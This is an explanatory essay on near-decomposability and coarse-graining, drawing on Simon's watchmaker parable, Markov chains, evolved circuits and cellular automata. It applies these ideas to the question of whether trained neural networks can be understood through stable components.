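# When stable components let us analyse a system without computing its lowest level

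## The question and the concepts it needs

A computer script that runs the command c = a + b stores the sum of a and b in c. If a is 2 and b is 3, we can predict that c will be 5 without knowing the physical states of the processor's transistors, of which there may be billions. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, treat the script as a model case. The value of c depends on a and b, and many different arrangements of hardware would produce the same result. Much of science relies on similar shortcuts. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas cylinder from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, without tracking individual molecules. What makes such shortcuts possible, and how far do they extend to systems that nobody designed?

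Engineers deliberately design computers so that they can be analysed without calculating every voltage. A wire in a processor carries a continuous voltage, which drifts with noise, heat and small differences in manufacture. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) begin with a design that takes no precautions against this. Its blocks copy or invert the brightness of an image, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and the voltages between for greys. Every block adds a small error. Since a slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different grey, later blocks cannot remove the error, and the picture gets worse as the system grows. Digital design avoids this by using voltages to represent only 0 and 1. Anything below a low threshold counts as 0, anything above a high threshold counts as 1, and voltages in between have no guaranteed meaning.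 Outputs must meet tighter limits than inputs. The difference is called a noise margin, and it allows a signal to pick up some noise on the wire and still arrive as a valid 0 or 1. Each block restores the signal before the next one receives it, so an engineer can connect blocks using only their input-output tables.

Therefore, c is independent of the transistors only while the hardware stays within tolerances, and sometimes it does not. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues (2021) report fleeting calculation errors in processor cores that had passed their manufacturing tests. On such a core, c depends on the state of particular transistors.

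A system without a designer may never have had these tolerances. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, to configure 100 logic cells on a chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, and the algorithm scored candidates only on their output. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then held as many cells as he could at constant values without harming the behaviour, which left 32 that he could not hold constant. Some of these had no wired path to the output, and Thompson suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also faltered at temperatures outside the range in which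 it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another region of the same chip.

Thompson notes that human designers prevent such effects by breaking a system into small parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at successively higher levels. His experiment shows that a system can perform a task reliably even when the obvious diagram of its parts omits influences that matter. It concerns one small circuit, so we cannot infer from it how often undesigned systems turn out like this.

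### Parts and levels

A *component* is a part of a system that one can describe on its own, with inputs, outputs and a role. The adder in a processor is a component that takes in two numbers and outputs their sum. A *boundary* is whatever separates a component from the rest of the system, so that the two influence each other only through it. The adder's boundary is its input and output wires. The wiring diagram of Thompson's chip suggested similar boundaries, but the unwired cells influenced the rest of the circuit across them.

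The *micro level* is the detailed description of a system. A *macro level* is a coarser description whose variables are functions of the detailed one. For the script, the voltages belong to the micro level and the values of a, b and c to a macro level. A *coarse-graining* is the rule that maps micro states to macro states. It discards detail by mapping many micro states to one macro state, as when every voltage below the low threshold becomes a 0. The labels "micro" and "macro" are relative, because a voltage is itself a coarse summary of where many electrons are.

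Dividing a system into parts saves work, and so does moving to a coarser level. People often do both at once, which makes it easy to take them for one thing. An example in Rosas and colleagues' paper separates them: two machines that run side by side and never influence each other. Suppose each machine has ten possible states. A single table for the pair needs 100 rows, one for every combination, while two separate tables need only 20 rows in all. With ten such machines the figures are ten billion and 100. Yet the separate tables still record every state of every machine, so the saving comes from the division alone. (Ignoring one machine altogether would count as a coarse-graining, and this is the use to which Rosas and colleagues put the example.)

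The opposite case comes from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same simple rule. In the automaton known as rule 150, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is odd, and 0 if it is even. If six cells are joined in a ring and start as 100000, the next two states are 110001 and 101010. The number of 1s goes from one to three and stays at three, so its parity (whether it is odd or even) doesn't change. This holds for any starting state, because each cell is counted in three sums. The new number of 1s is therefore odd exactly when three times the old number is odd, which happens exactly when the old number is odd. The ring has 64 possible states, but the parity, a single bit, is enough to predict the parity at every later step. Dividing the ring into parts doesn't help here, because flipping any one cell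 reverses the parity, so no smaller group of cells determines it.

Dividing a system into parts to save computation works well when the parts interact weakly, a property called near-decomposability. Describing it at a coarser level works when that level is closed, meaning that its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro description would. There may also be computationally irreducible processes, for which no method is faster than running every step.

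### Predicting, explaining and changing

Whether a description is good enough depends on what it is for. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies a processor from an early video game console, with 3,510 transistors, whose workings are already known. Earlier work had produced a complete wiring diagram and a simulator that reproduces the voltage on every wire and runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator predicts the processor's behaviour almost perfectly, but it is a poor explanation, because students of computer architecture learn how a processor works from registers, adders and a cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, mostly ignoring individual transistors.

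Jonas and Kording then disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled, and a researcher who did not know the chip might have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, for example as parts of an adder, and the result would probably not carry over to other games.

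The three aims therefore have different requirements. Prediction requires variables that carry enough information about the future, and the parity of the ring does this without any components. Explanation requires more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a long philosophical literature in which a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour, so a summary of regularities does not qualify. Changing behaviour by acting on one part requires a boundary that survives the intervention, so that the effect occurs where it is intended and other functions stay the same. Disabling the Donkey Kong transistor stops Donkey Kong, but it also damages whatever else uses the same adder, and three games are too few to find out what that is.

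A widely shared definition of understanding in neural network research combines these aims. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count someone as understanding a network's decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms enables them to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as control. They later list monitoring, modifying and predicting as separate goals. Williams and colleagues add that different ways of dividing up the same network may suit different goals. If so, a division that has been shown to work for prediction still has to be tested for intervention.

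### What is inside a trained neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons form *layers*, and each layer works on the numbers that earlier layers produced, called *activations*. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each input.

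Programmers write the network's layout and training procedure, but not its weights. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. A trained network is closer to Thompson's circuit than to an ordinary processor, because an automatic procedure rewarded good output and usually nothing in the reward favoured parts that a person could recognise. The chips underneath are conventional digital hardware, so the undesigned part is the arrangement of the weights.

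Large language models predict the next fragment of a text, called a token, and most use a design called the transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. Its layers contain *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each available position, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Blocks of neurons then process the result at each position separately.

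Neurons, attention heads and layers have turned out to be awkward choices of component, although they are the obvious candidates because programmers built them into the network. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks, have therefore looked for units that are spread across multiple neurons.

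The most important of these is the *feature*, a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are 1,000 numbers that define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Positive sentiment in a sentence might correspond to one such direction. Many authors also use "feature" for the direction itself. Williams and colleagues recommend calling the property in the world the "content" and the pattern inside the network the "vehicle". The distinction matters because researchers can identify a pattern correctly but still be wrong about what it represents.

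*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features overlap. For example, a plane can represent three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes this false reading. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if few features are active at a time. Features interfere less in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where a great many directions can be almost at right angles to one another. But the overlap still makes components harder to find, because changing the activations along one direction slightly changes the readings along others.

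A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers take to carry out one behaviour, such as completing a particular kind of sentence. One common way to test such a claim is *ablation*, in which the researcher removes a part's contribution, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average over many inputs, and sees how the output changes. This is the neural-network version of disabling a transistor, and the Donkey Kong case applies to it directly. An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part under the conditions of the test, but it does not by itself establish what the part does.

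### Full access to the weights

With most natural systems, we can blame our lack of understanding on not knowing the micro level. We can't do so with neural networks, because anyone with a network's files can read every weight, record every activation and change any number to see what follows. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that this amounts to a complete description of the computation, yet nobody they knew could say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. Research has advanced since then, but Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field still had considerable work to do before it met most of its goals.

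Researchers can also repeat every run exactly if programmers fix the order in which the computer adds numbers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial language-model services give varying answers to the same question even when the user switches random sampling off. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), citing that work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. The answers vary because computers round their sums, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. As with the faulty processor cores, a low-level detail that should not have affected the answers did.

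The obstacle is the lack of a useful coarser description, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it does for networks that perform complex tasks. They argue that most of what such a network contains comes from a world full of arbitrary particulars (balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them), and that no summary can omit these and still perform the task. They also reject the comparison with a gas. Temperature and pressure can stand in for a gas's atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and bear traces of its whole history. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that nothing guarantees a satisfying description, but considers it reasonable to expect one that is shorter than a list of all the weights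 and activities.

These positions are closer than they look. A description can be much shorter than the weights and still be too long for anyone to grasp. Even if Lillicrap and Kording's argument is right, it concerns only a compact model that performs as well as the whole network. Someone might still be able to explain how the network handles one narrow task, or find one part that can be changed safely, without understanding the rest.

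## Parts that interact weakly

Studying one part of a system and ignoring the rest is reasonable if the rest has little influence on that part. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

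Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In his numerical example, with eight cubicles in three rooms, the heat-flow coefficient between neighbouring cubicles is 100 if they share a room and only 1 or 2 if a room wall separates them. He proposes that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the parts affect one another only through aggregates. In the building, we can therefore calculate temperatures for the first few hours one room at a time, and after that one thermometer per room is enough to predict how they will change.

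Both shortcuts described earlier are therefore available, but at different times. We can divide the system by treating the rooms separately, which keeps every thermometer reading. We can also coarse-grain it by replacing the readings in a room with a single temperature, but this works only once the room has settled.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved the mathematical result behind these propositions. They were thinking of economics, where people often study one market as if the others did not change. Their theorem covers linear systems, in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of the present values. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, restate it by writing the table of weights as A = A\* + εC, where A\* contains only influences inside the parts, C allows influences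 between them, and ε is a small number. For any error we are willing to accept, there is some ε small enough that the system first behaves as if the parts did not influence one another, and later changes slowly because they do. The theorem does not specify how small ε has to be in a given case.

### A chain with four states

Four states are enough to see this in numbers. A Markov chain is a system that moves at each step from its present state to the next with fixed probabilities, regardless of what it did before. Let states 1 and 2 form part A and states 3 and 4 form part B, with these probabilities:

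| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The only transitions between the parts are between states 1 and 3. Suppose the chain starts in state 1. After four steps, the probabilities of the four states are 0.470, 0.480, 0.031 and 0.019. The two states in part A have nearly equal probabilities, which together still make up 95% of the total. After 35 steps, the probabilities are 0.369, 0.375, 0.131 and 0.125, so about a quarter of the total has moved to B, and the two states within each part are still almost equal. All four probabilities eventually approach 0.25. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) call the early equalization within parts "short-term stabilization" and the slow movement of probability between them "middle-run evolution".

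The eigenvalues of the table separate these processes. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of probabilities shrinks at each step, and this chain has four:

- The even spread, with 0.25 in every state, has eigenvalue 1 and never changes.
- An excess in A with a matching shortage in B has eigenvalue 0.9805. It takes about 35 steps to halve.
- An excess in states 1 and 3 with a shortage in 2 and 4 has eigenvalue 0.20.
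- An excess in states 1 and 4 with a shortage in 2 and 3 has eigenvalue 0.1795.

The patterns with eigenvalues near 0.2 are imbalances inside the parts, and they shrink to less than 0.2% of their original size in four steps. If we closed the door completely, the eigenvalue 0.1795 would become 0.20 and 0.9805 would become 1. Each part would settle internally much as before, but the imbalance between the parts would never shrink.

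Once the parts have settled, we can replace the four states with two. About half of A's probability is then in state 1, so the chance of leaving A in one step is about half of 0.02, or 0.01. A two-state model with a 0.01 chance of switching in each direction has eigenvalues 1 and 0.98, and the exact value of the second is 0.9805. The model predicts that A holds 0.747 of the probability after 35 steps and 0.566 after 100. The correct figures are 0.745 and 0.568.

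### When the approximation fails

Suppose we increase c, the probability of crossing between states 1 and 3, and reduce the probability of staying put by the same amount. The two-state model has a slow eigenvalue of 1 − c, whereas the exact value is 0.6 − c + √(0.16 + c²). The table shows both values and the number of steps an imbalance between the parts takes to halve.

| Crossing probability c | Two-state eigenvalue | Exact eigenvalue | Steps to halve, two-state | Steps to halve, exact |
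|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.9805 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.9123 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.8472 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.7657 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.7211 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The two-state model always makes the exchange too fast, because it assumes that half of A's probability is always in state 1, the state through which it leaves. Probability actually leaves state 1 before state 2 can fully replace it. With c at 0.02, the resulting shortage in state 1 is tiny. With c at 0.40, the model predicts an exchange almost twice as fast as the real one, and the grouping has become arbitrary because state 1 is linked equally strongly to states 2 and 3. With c at 0.60, the strongest link in the chain crosses the supposed boundary between the groups. There is no sharp threshold at which the model fails. Someone who needs the halving time to within 5% can use it at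 0.02 but not at 0.10.

A small c is not enough either. Suppose we keep c at 0.02 but reduce the links inside the parts from 0.40 to 0.02. The two-state model still predicts that an imbalance halves in 34 steps, but the correct figure is now 59, because the parts no longer settle before probability leaks out of them. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) state the general condition in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*: the time to escape from a group must be longer than the time any group takes to mix internally.

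Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, turned these considerations into error estimates. In his analysis, the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between parts, the conditioning of each part (roughly, how much its equilibrium shifts when its probabilities change slightly) and the indecomposability of each part (how far it is from splitting into separate parts itself). The chain with weak internal links has low indecomposability. Courtois also showed how to calculate corrections of order ε² from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the separate parts.

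According to *Near complete decomposability*, the error of Courtois's method for long-run probabilities is in general of order ε, so halving the coupling roughly halves the error. For our chain, the method's error in the slow eigenvalue is about 1.25c², so halving c cuts it to a quarter. The method gets our chain's long-run probabilities exactly right because the chain is symmetric. A chain is called lumpable if a coarser chain can replace it without error, and chains with weakly coupled parts are close to being lumpable. Dayar and Stewart use this fact in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* to calculate upper and lower limits on the long-run probability of each part.

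All of these estimates require measuring the inside of the parts as well as the links between them. Knowing only that a chain is nearly decomposable doesn't help much in the worst case. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives a nearly decomposable chain for which a general bound on the error from grouping states cannot be tightened, so a better bound needs stricter conditions.

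### Finding the parts and measuring the links

So far we have been given the grouping. When we aren't, we can sometimes infer it from the system's behaviour. Meyer and Wessell use the theory to do this. They run a chain and look for states whose probabilities have become nearly equal. In our example this works after four steps, when 0.470 and 0.480 are clearly separated from 0.031 and 0.019. But Meyer and Wessell point out that no fixed value of the coupling separates nearly decomposable systems from others, and that calculating the most weakly coupled division exactly is feasible only for very small problems.

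Dividing a system in the wrong place can make a simplified model of it inaccurate. Yu and colleagues tested this on a standard model of a power grid, built from three identical networks joined by a few extra lines. The state of each node is an angle that shows where it is in its electrical cycle. They simulated the full nonlinear equations, then replaced all the angles in one group of nodes with a single angle and ran the simulation again. When the group was one of the three networks, the rest of the grid behaved almost as before. When they instead cut the grid in two at an arbitrary place and replaced the angles in one of the pieces, the results differed greatly from the full simulation. The grid was the same in both tests, so near-decomposability depends on how a system is divided as well as on the system itself.

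Yu and colleagues also doubt that many natural networks meet the conditions of the original theorem, which requires every state to belong to exactly one part and all the parts to settle before any of them leaks much. They see little reason for such uniformity to arise spontaneously in large, varied networks. They instead score each candidate group separately, averaging how likely a random walker is to remain inside it and how thoroughly the walker has mixed there. Groups can overlap, and some states can belong to none. On the power grid, the three correct groups scored between 0.75 and 0.81, and the arbitrary ones scored 0.61 and 0.65. This is a more modest use of the theory, because we can identify one part to treat separately without assuming that the whole system divides neatly.

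Simon notes that an economy looks nearly decomposable by industry when we consider flows of raw materials and half-finished goods, but that household consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors. He says the notion of near decomposability needs slight modification to accommodate this. That may be optimistic, because a part that connects strongly to almost everything lets the others affect one another through it, and an analysis that leaves it out could miss much of their interaction.

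It can also be unclear what makes a link weak. Simon notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. For example, a thin wire in his building might run from a thermostat in one room to a heater in another. The wire carries hardly any heat, so a table of heat flows would show a negligible link, yet a small change of temperature in the first room can switch on the heater in the second. Ando and Simon's theorem excludes such cases because it applies to linear systems, where a small influence has a proportionally small effect. It doesn't cover systems with switches and thresholds. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, Paul Cilliers makes the related objection that the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He finds it a little optimistic to assume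 that they matter less than the rest.

Simon had a similar dispute with the physicist Walter Elsasser, who held that the detailed structure of proteins would eventually influence a living cell at every level and could not simply be averaged out. Simon replied that the details that control slow development can be separated from those that control fast metabolism. His reply is correct if the cell is nearly decomposable, but the theorem cannot establish that it is, so someone has to measure the couplings. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about summarising a brain or a neural network, described earlier, raise the same empirical question.

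Whether the theory's conditions hold may depend on the process that changes the system. Shpak and colleagues applied the theory to populations of genotypes that evolve by mutation and selection. If mutations change only one letter at a time and are rare enough, the conditions hold in a wide range of cases. The population then settles quickly around a local optimum and moves slowly between optima. The conditions appear difficult to meet with genetic recombination, probably because it can produce offspring that differ from both parents in many letters, whereas each mutation changes only one.

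### The watchmaker argument

Simon believes that near-decomposability is common in nature, even though vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have it. He explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

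Simon assumes one chance in 100 of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. At that rate, Tempus finishes a watch in only 44 of every million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 smaller assemblies for each watch, but about nine in ten of his attempts at an assembly succeed. Simon concludes that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

This figure is wrong by a factor of about two. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for an MIT course on computer systems, gives a corrected calculation that Saltzer credits largely to colleagues. If the probability of an interruption is p, adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and the watchmaker must assemble all the earlier parts before each attempt. An assembly of k parts therefore takes ((1 − p)^−k − 1)/p steps on average. With p at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps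 for each watch and Hora about 1,174, a ratio of roughly 1,970. Simon had multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly.

The argument still holds after the correction, but the size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on p. If interruptions are ten times rarer, with p at 0.001, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus by the same formula. Simon warns against taking the numerical estimate seriously, though he expects that his assumptions understate the advantage of hierarchy in biology. He draws the qualitative lesson that complex systems evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, and that hierarchies are therefore the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

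That lesson applies only to a process that builds systems piece by piece and loses unfinished work when interrupted. Not every form of evolution works this way. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm, for example, varied complete circuits. Training a neural network also adjusts a complete network at every step, and the network doesn't fall apart if training is interrupted. Training might favour separable parts for other reasons, but the parable is no reason to expect them.

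The stability of subassemblies also does not by itself show that they interact weakly. Hora's finished watches are no less complex than Tempus's, and the parable gives no reason to think that their parts interact less. In a running mechanical watch each wheel drives the next, so stopping one stops the train, however the watchmaker put it together. Simon's essay moves from hierarchy to near-decomposability by observing that links inside subsystems are usually stronger than links between them. His examples support this. Covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often act between molecules. But this evidence is separate from the parable, and we have to gather it again for each kind of system.

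The examples may also be a biased sample. Simon acknowledges that important complex systems that are not hierarchical might largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would exceed our memory and computing capacity. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical or whether it looks hierarchical because we overlook the parts that are not. Saltzer suggests that the weather may be an example of the second possibility. He thinks meteorologists use hierarchical models because these are tractable, not because they represent the weather well.

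### Dividing and localising as research strategies

Researchers usually have to divide a system before they know how its parts are coupled, so they need ways to judge a division as they go. In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt proposes one based on whether the system's properties are aggregative. A property is aggregative if, with respect to that property, the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Such a property must stay the same when we swap parts for similar ones or rearrange them, change only in amount when we add or remove parts, survive taking the system apart and reassembling it, and not depend on parts helping or hindering one another. The mass of a watch meets these four conditions almost perfectly, but its ability to keep time does not, because the watch stops working if its wheels are rearranged.

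Systems meet the conditions to different degrees, and one way of dividing a system may meet them better than another. In Simon's building, the total heat in a room is the same whichever cubicle holds it. But the rate at which heat leaves the room depends at first on the temperature of the cubicles next to the outer partition walls. The average temperature determines the rate only after the cubicle temperatures have evened out. A researcher who measured only in that later period could easily conclude that the arrangement of the cubicles never mattered.

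Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, warns that a system can look more aggregative than it is when we use approximations, or when we take results from conditions where a division of it into parts works and apply them where it doesn't. He adds that evolved systems in particular may require several complementary divisions.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) examines how scientists proceed when they cannot yet check such conditions. Decomposition, in their usage, means assuming that an activity of the whole consists of simpler activities, and localisation means assigning each of these to a particular part. Both research strategies may fail, for example because the behaviour depends mostly on how the parts interact. Even then they can be useful, because how a simple assignment fails often shows what it left out.

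In 1897 Eduard Buchner discovered that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells. He wrongly attributed this to a single substance in the juice, which he named zymase. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young filtered yeast juice into two fractions and found that they fermented sugar together but not separately. Biochemists later established that fermentation is a chain of about a dozen reactions, most with their own enzyme, and that these reactions depend on one another for shared helper molecules. Removing either fraction stopped fermentation, so an experimenter who relied only on removal could have named either one as the substance responsible.

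## Prediction at a coarser level and computational irreducibility

Dividing a system into parts doesn't help when every part matters equally, but there may still be a quick way to predict the system. For example, in Rule 150 each cell takes the parity of the sum of itself and its two neighbours. If we trace a cell back two steps, the sum includes the cell itself three times, each neighbour twice and each cell two places away once. Adding a value twice never changes whether a sum is odd, so only the cell itself and the two cells two places away matter. The same reasoning applies to pairs of double steps, so after four steps only the cell itself and the two cells four places away matter, and so on for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so we can compute the state after a million steps in seven passes along the row.

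### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that many processes have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much computation as running all million steps. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), he reached this view through numerical experiments on cellular automata, which he sorts into four classes. Class 1 automata settle into a fixed state, class 2 automata produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 automata look random, and class 4 automata produce localised structures that move and collide. Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

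Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that even if he is right, science need not stop looking for solvable models of such systems and simply simulate them, because doing so assumes we want every detail of the future. We usually want much less, and a physical model is normally valid only down to a certain resolution anyway.

Computational irreducibility is also hard to define precisely, because it isn't always clear how to compare the effort of two computations, and it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. The firmest results concern universal automata, such as rule 110, which can carry out any computation that any computer can. No algorithm can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of a universal automaton, such as whether a given starting row ever dies out. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and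 Goldenfeld treat this property, undecidability, as equivalent to irreducibility "for lack of a better choice". The two are not quite the same, because undecidability here concerns questions about an unlimited future. Anyone can find the state of rule 110 after a million steps by running it for that many steps.

### Running first or summarising first

Each rule in these experiments assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight patterns that a cell and its two neighbours can form. The eight outputs, read as a binary number, give the number that names the rule, so there are 256 such "elementary" rules.

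| Cell with its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 146 belongs to class 3, and its rows look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide each row into groups of three cells and replace each group with 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise. They find that the resulting rows, taken every third step, follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules.

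We can check this by hand. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if the pattern above it is 111, 100 or 001. Suppose three neighbouring cells all become 1, and call the five cells above them a to e. If abc is 100, then bcd starts with 00 and must be 001. That makes cde either 010 or 011, and both give 0. If abc is 001, then bcd is 010 or 011, which also give 0. So abc must be 111, which forces d and e to be 1 as well. Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five 1s in a row. By the same argument, those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A group is 111 after three steps exactly when all nine cells in that group and the groups on either side started as 1s, which matches rule 128 applied to the summaries.

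The general condition is that running the detailed rule and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule. In symbols, P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a, where f is the detailed rule, T is the number of detailed steps per coarse step, P is the summary and g is the coarse rule. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. If the condition holds for one coarse step from every starting row, it holds for any number of coarse steps.

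An equivalent test is whether any two rows with the same summary always lead to rows with the same summary. Rule 146 fails this test if we group its cells in pairs and write 1 for 11 and 0 for any other pair. The rows 001100 and 001101 both have the summary 010. After two steps, the middle pair is 11 for the first row and 10 for the second, so no coarse rule can be right for both. Whether a coarser level is closed depends on the choice of summary as well as on the system.

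With groups of three cells, each update of the coarse rule, rule 128, replaces nine updates of rule 146 (three cells over three steps). Rule 128 also lets us skip the intermediate steps, because a group is 111 after 300 steps of rule 146 exactly when the 603 cells centred on it all started as 1s. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, but the example shows that a process can look random in detail while some facts about its distant future are easy to work out.

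### How common coarser rules are, and what they are worth

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse rules for all 256 elementary automata. The number of possible two-valued summaries grows quickly with group size, from 14 for pairs to 65,534 for groups of four, not counting the two that give every group the same value. They tried all of these up to groups of four. They also used a method that merges two states of a group and then keeps merging others until the result is consistent or only one state is left. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap 0 and 1. Rule 154 belongs to the well-behaved class 2, so the failures are not just the rules that look most complicated. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the cause is limited computing power rather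 than something deeper, but they do not know.

This high success rate is surprising because the condition is very demanding. When Israeli and Goldenfeld drew rules for four-state cells at random, they found a two-valued summary about once in 16 million attempts. For pairs of cells in an elementary automaton, which also have four states, they succeeded with about a third of the rules. The rates differ because the 64 entries in the table for a pair rule all follow from the eight entries of the original rule. As the groups get larger, the table grows but the information needed to generate it does not. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarser description at a large enough scale. They offer numerical evidence but no proof.

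Some of these successes are nearly worthless, even when the prediction is exact for all future time. Rule 110 is universal, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld reduce it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step and stays there. They group its cells in fives and replace each group with 1 if it is 01010 and with 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, because the middle 0 must come from 111, 100 or 000 in the previous row. If it comes from 111, the 1 on its left must come from 011, so the first cell comes from 001 or 101 and is 1 instead of 0. If it comes from 100 or 000, the 1 on its right must come from 001, so the last cell comes from 010 or 011 and is again 1. The pattern can therefore appear only in the starting row, and every group is replaced with 0 from then on.

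Part of the evidence for the conjecture consists of this kind of success, because Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often an automaton has some pattern that it cannot produce. They also ran a more demanding test on randomly generated rules, allowing only summaries that assign the same number of states to each of the two values. Rules with more regular tables were still more likely to have a coarser description.

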